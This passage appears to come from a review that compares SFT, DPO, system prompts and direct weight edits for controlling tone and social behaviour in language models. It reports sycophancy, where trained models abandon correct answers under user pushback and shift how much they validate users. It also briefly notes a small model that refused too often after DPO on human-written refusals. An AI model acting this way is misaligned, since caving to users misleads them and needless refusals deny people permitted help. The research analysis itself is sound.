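Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of SFT and DPO on the three social measures depends on whether a lower score or a smaller change counts as better. For example, suppose SFT lowers a model's indirectness by 1.4 points and DPO raises it by 0.1. SFT is better if hedging is a fault, but DPO is better if the aim is to leave the model's manner unchanged. Zhao and colleagues don't say which method is better on these measures, since a model that hedges or validates less hasn't necessarily improved or got worse. Less validation may be right for someone who behaved badly, but it could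 be a serious fault in a counsellor.

Combining several measures into one number can hide changes altogether. The study has seven measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If s₁ to s₇ are a model's shifts on these measures, in standard deviations, two possible summaries are

signed summary = |s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇| / 7

total movement = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s₇|) / 7

A shift of +1 on one measure and −1 on another adds nothing to the signed summary but 2/7 to the total movement. Across all prompted and trained models, total movement was on average twice the signed summary. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have counted as unchanged on the signed summary, even though each had at least one measure that moved by more than one standard deviation.

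DPO's small average shifts also hide differences between groups. Models trained on Democrats' opinions validated authors about 0.3 points more than those trained on Republicans' opinions. In one post, a man left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. The Democrat model criticised the employer, while the Republican model defended workplace policies. The change in warmth therefore partly reflects the views on work and family that the models learned.

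On two other tests, lower numbers are clearly better. When a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, models trained with SFT lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy, and those trained with DPO lost 5.1. Most of that difference comes from OLMo, and Llama did slightly better with SFT. When challenged, Llama also abandoned a correct answer in 18.2% of cases after SFT and 23.3% after DPO. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences on a single model may be due to chance.

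### Reframing negative explanations

SFT and DPO also differed in a study of how people explain bad events. According to a long-standing theory, people prone to depression tend to blame such events on personal, permanent and far-reaching causes. Therapists can help them find less self-critical explanations, such as replacing "This failure proves I'm worthless" with "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities".

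In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite explanations in this way. They sampled several rewrites of each passage from the untrained models, and an evaluator model scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four measures. They used the rewrite with the highest average score as the chosen reply and the one with the lowest as the rejected reply, if the two averages differed by at least half a point.

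For the matched comparison, DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained either with SFT on the chosen rewrites or with DPO on the preference pairs, using the same hyperparameters. Higher scores are better on every measure, including avoidance of catastrophising (treating a setback as a disaster).

| | Original model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to a healthier explanation | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| Avoids catastrophising | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
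| Constructive coping | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.21 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.82 |

DPO improved all four scores, and its gains on the first three were about three to six times as large as SFT's. SFT lowered coherence by 0.19, equivalent to about one rewrite in five losing a point. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, and say the reference model protected DPO from it.

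The preference pairs may explain the result just as well. Coherence was one of the four measures used to rank the rewrites, so some of DPO's rejected examples showed the model what an incoherent rewrite looks like. SFT used only the better attempts, which an untrained model could already produce. This could explain why SFT gained so little, though not why its coherence fell. Using the same learning rate for both methods may also be unfair, because each may work best at a different one. The comparison also gives no margins of error.

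DPO also had an advantage because it was trained towards the same four measures used to grade it, so Zhou and colleagues ran some checks that didn't use them. Absolutist words, a known sign of unhealthy thinking, became half as frequent after DPO. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, an expert chose the DPO output in 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 79. These checks are good evidence that DPO improved the rewrites, but they didn't include SFT, so the evidence that SFT did worse than DPO comes only from the original four measures.

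DPO's reference model doesn't always prevent forgetting. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a small language model to refuse unsafe requests. When people had written the chosen refusals, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. These problems did not appear with refusals the model had generated itself. The reframing study's pairs also came from untrained models' own output, which may have helped DPO there.

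### When extra preference pairs made no clear difference

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for preference data. Seven experts spent about a year producing 2,782 example replies for SFT and 5,386 preference pairs, meant to make a model's answers consistent with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The researchers mixed these into a much larger training set for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

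They trained three versions, all with SFT and then DPO on the ordinary data. The baseline used none of the experts' data, the second version added their example replies, and the third added both the replies and the pairs. Comparing the second and third versions therefore tests the effect of adding the experts' pairs, but not the effect of DPO itself, because both versions had it.

Three senior members of the expert team compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. This gave 450 judgements per comparison, except in the second row, which has 448 because two are missing.

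| | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against example replies | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against replies and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Example replies against replies and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The example replies made a large difference, even though they were only about a thousandth of the SFT data. Adding the pairs produced a lead of 7.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). One assessor preferred the version with the pairs by 37.3% to 24.0%, which was significant. Another preferred it by 36.7% to 28.0%, which was not, and the third saw practically no difference. The three assessors' agreement on individual prompts was barely above chance (kappa = 0.036).

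A rough calculation shows how much this result can exclude. Treating the 150 prompts as the independent observations, the standard error of the lead is

√[(0.280 + 0.209 − 0.071²) / 150] ≈ 0.057

so a 95% interval runs from about −4 to +18 points. This excludes a benefit as large as that of the example replies, which put their model 37 points ahead of the baseline. It doesn't exclude a lead of 10 or 15 points, or no lead at all. If the true split among prompts with a clear winner were 57 to 43, as in the individual judgements, the researchers would need about 300 such prompts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They had only 150 prompts in total, many without a clear winner.

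There are also reasons to expect a small effect. In 91% of the pairs, an expert had written or edited the chosen reply, so it usually resembled the data the model had already seen in SFT. Many of the rejected replies came from other models, and the counselling experiments suggest that such replies may teach a model little about its own mistakes.

The result is even weaker evidence about style, because under the guidelines minor stylistic differences should generally not decide a comparison. Sencar and colleagues did measure one aspect of style, length. The two versions averaged 340 and 335 words per answer, but the longest answer was 2,188 words without the new pairs and 913 with them. The pairs may have reduced a tendency to ramble that the averages don't show.

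### Editing a simple tone into the weights

For a simple tone, a developer may not need training examples at all. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, developed a method that starts from the same kind of vector as the vector injection used for emotions and personality. They computed it from 10,000 instructions, given with and without a style prompt, and scaled it to length 1 to get a style direction r. They then changed each matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

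new W = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

Here rᵀ is r written as a row. For an input u, the original matrix produces Wu, and the edited one produces

Wu + α · (rᵀWu) · r

The number rᵀWu is the amount of the original output that lies in the style direction. With α at 1.2, that part becomes 2.2 times as large and the rest stays the same. This edit amplifies whatever style is already there, whereas vector injection adds a fixed amount. The edit adds nothing to the prompt and doesn't slow the model down.

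Xu and Sheng compared the edit with a system prompt and DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. They trained each DPO version on 10,000 samples GPT-4 generated. GPT-4 also rated quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether each reply followed the style.

| | Quality, all eight styles | Followed the style | Quality, poetic | Followed the poetic style |
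|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 0% | 7.85 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% | 7.58 | 97% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% | 7.93 | 89% |
| Direct edit | 7.13 | 95% | 7.17 | 92% |
| Direct edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% | 8.12 | 97% |

DPO produced better replies than the edit but followed the style less often. Xu and Sheng think DPO teaches a model to apply a style selectively, so that it returns to neutral prose in unfamiliar situations. The training data may also have lowered adherence, since DPO used data from GPT-4 while the edit used the model's own response to a style prompt. Combining the edit with DPO gave the best quality and nearly the best adherence. The study did not test SFT.

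On average, the system prompt followed styles more reliably (99%) than the edit (95%), although the paper's text describes the edit as much more reliable. The edit did better on mixtures, producing a pessimistic and poetic style in 95% of replies, while a system prompt for a mixed style succeeded in 75%.

The edit also outlasted the prompt in a test of long conversations, where the prompt stopped working at about turn 36. But the test software discarded the oldest text, including the system prompt, once the conversation exceeded 8,192 tokens. Software that always keeps the system prompt would avoid this failure.

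A direct edit also has side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 59.1% to 55.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 60.2% to 56.8%. Their scores on the other six benchmarks fell by 1.2 points or less. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes a model slightly more likely to make confident claims without support. Results also depend heavily on α. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 quality dropped to 5.23 and adherence to 45%.

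The edit can't supply a style or knowledge that the model lacks. When Xu and Sheng tried to create the persona of a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids, the results were inconsistent and less expert than those from a prompt. Like SFT and DPO, the edit requires access to the weights.

### Asking for one trait and getting another

Even a simple style prompt can have side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 13 common style words from 125 research papers on chatbots. (This is not the Cho who led the study of radio prompts.) They asked eight models to be friendly, professional, curious and so on, and paired each reply with a neutral one of similar length. An LLM judge decided which reply in each pair showed more of each of the 13 traits.

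Asking a model for one trait often changed others. On average, 59% of the possible side effects had a win rate at least 10 points from 50%. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly in everyday conversation, its replies seemed more professional than the neutral ones in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons.

Friendliness and formality conflict because the wording that makes a reply friendly also makes it less formal. Gemma 4 E4B's friendly replies, for example, added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes. The effects of one trait on another aren't always mutual. Asking for helpful replies made everyday conversation more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made it less helpful.

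For each model, Cho and colleagues then chose one side effect in everyday conversation and one in task-related requests, and tried four remedies. The simplest was to extend the prompt, for example to "Please be friendly but professional". Steering used vector injection to add the missing trait or subtract an unwanted one. For SFT, they trained the model on replies to the extended prompt. For DPO, they used those replies as the chosen ones and replies to the original prompt as the rejected ones. At test time, the steered and trained models received only the original prompt, such as "be friendly".

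The first two columns of the table show the average change in win rate. In the second, a positive number means a change in the wanted direction. The third column shows how often the requested trait crossed the 50% line and was effectively lost. The fourth shows how often the other trait ended up on the wanted side of that line.

| | Requested trait | Other trait | Requested trait lost | Side effect corrected |
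|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended prompt | −13.5 points | +28.5 points | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Steering | −21.9 points | +19.2 points | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| SFT | −22.1 points | +26.6 points | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| DPO | −26.9 points | +29.8 points | 58.3% | 50.0% |

Every remedy weakened the requested trait, and DPO weakened it most. DPO also had the largest average effect on the other trait, but its results were erratic. In everyday conversation, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's win rate for professionalism from 15% to 89%, but Gemma 4 31B's only from 16% to 17%.

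The pairs probably explain why DPO damaged the requested trait so much. A reply to "friendly but professional" tends to be both more professional and less friendly than a reply to "friendly". DPO learns from the whole difference between them, so it can reduce friendliness while increasing professionalism. In the study of social groups, by contrast, both replies in each pair were equally blunt, which gave DPO little signal to change how direct the model was. Developers can check for this problem before training by scoring a sample of chosen and rejected replies on the traits they want to keep.

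The extended prompt did best on three of the four measures, though its results also include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two closed models that Cho and colleagues could only prompt. Those two models don't explain its lead over DPO. Prompting corrected the side effect in 14 of 16 cases, and only 4 of the 16 involved closed models, so it succeeded in at least 10 of the 12 cases with open-weight models, compared with 6 for DPO and 10 for SFT.
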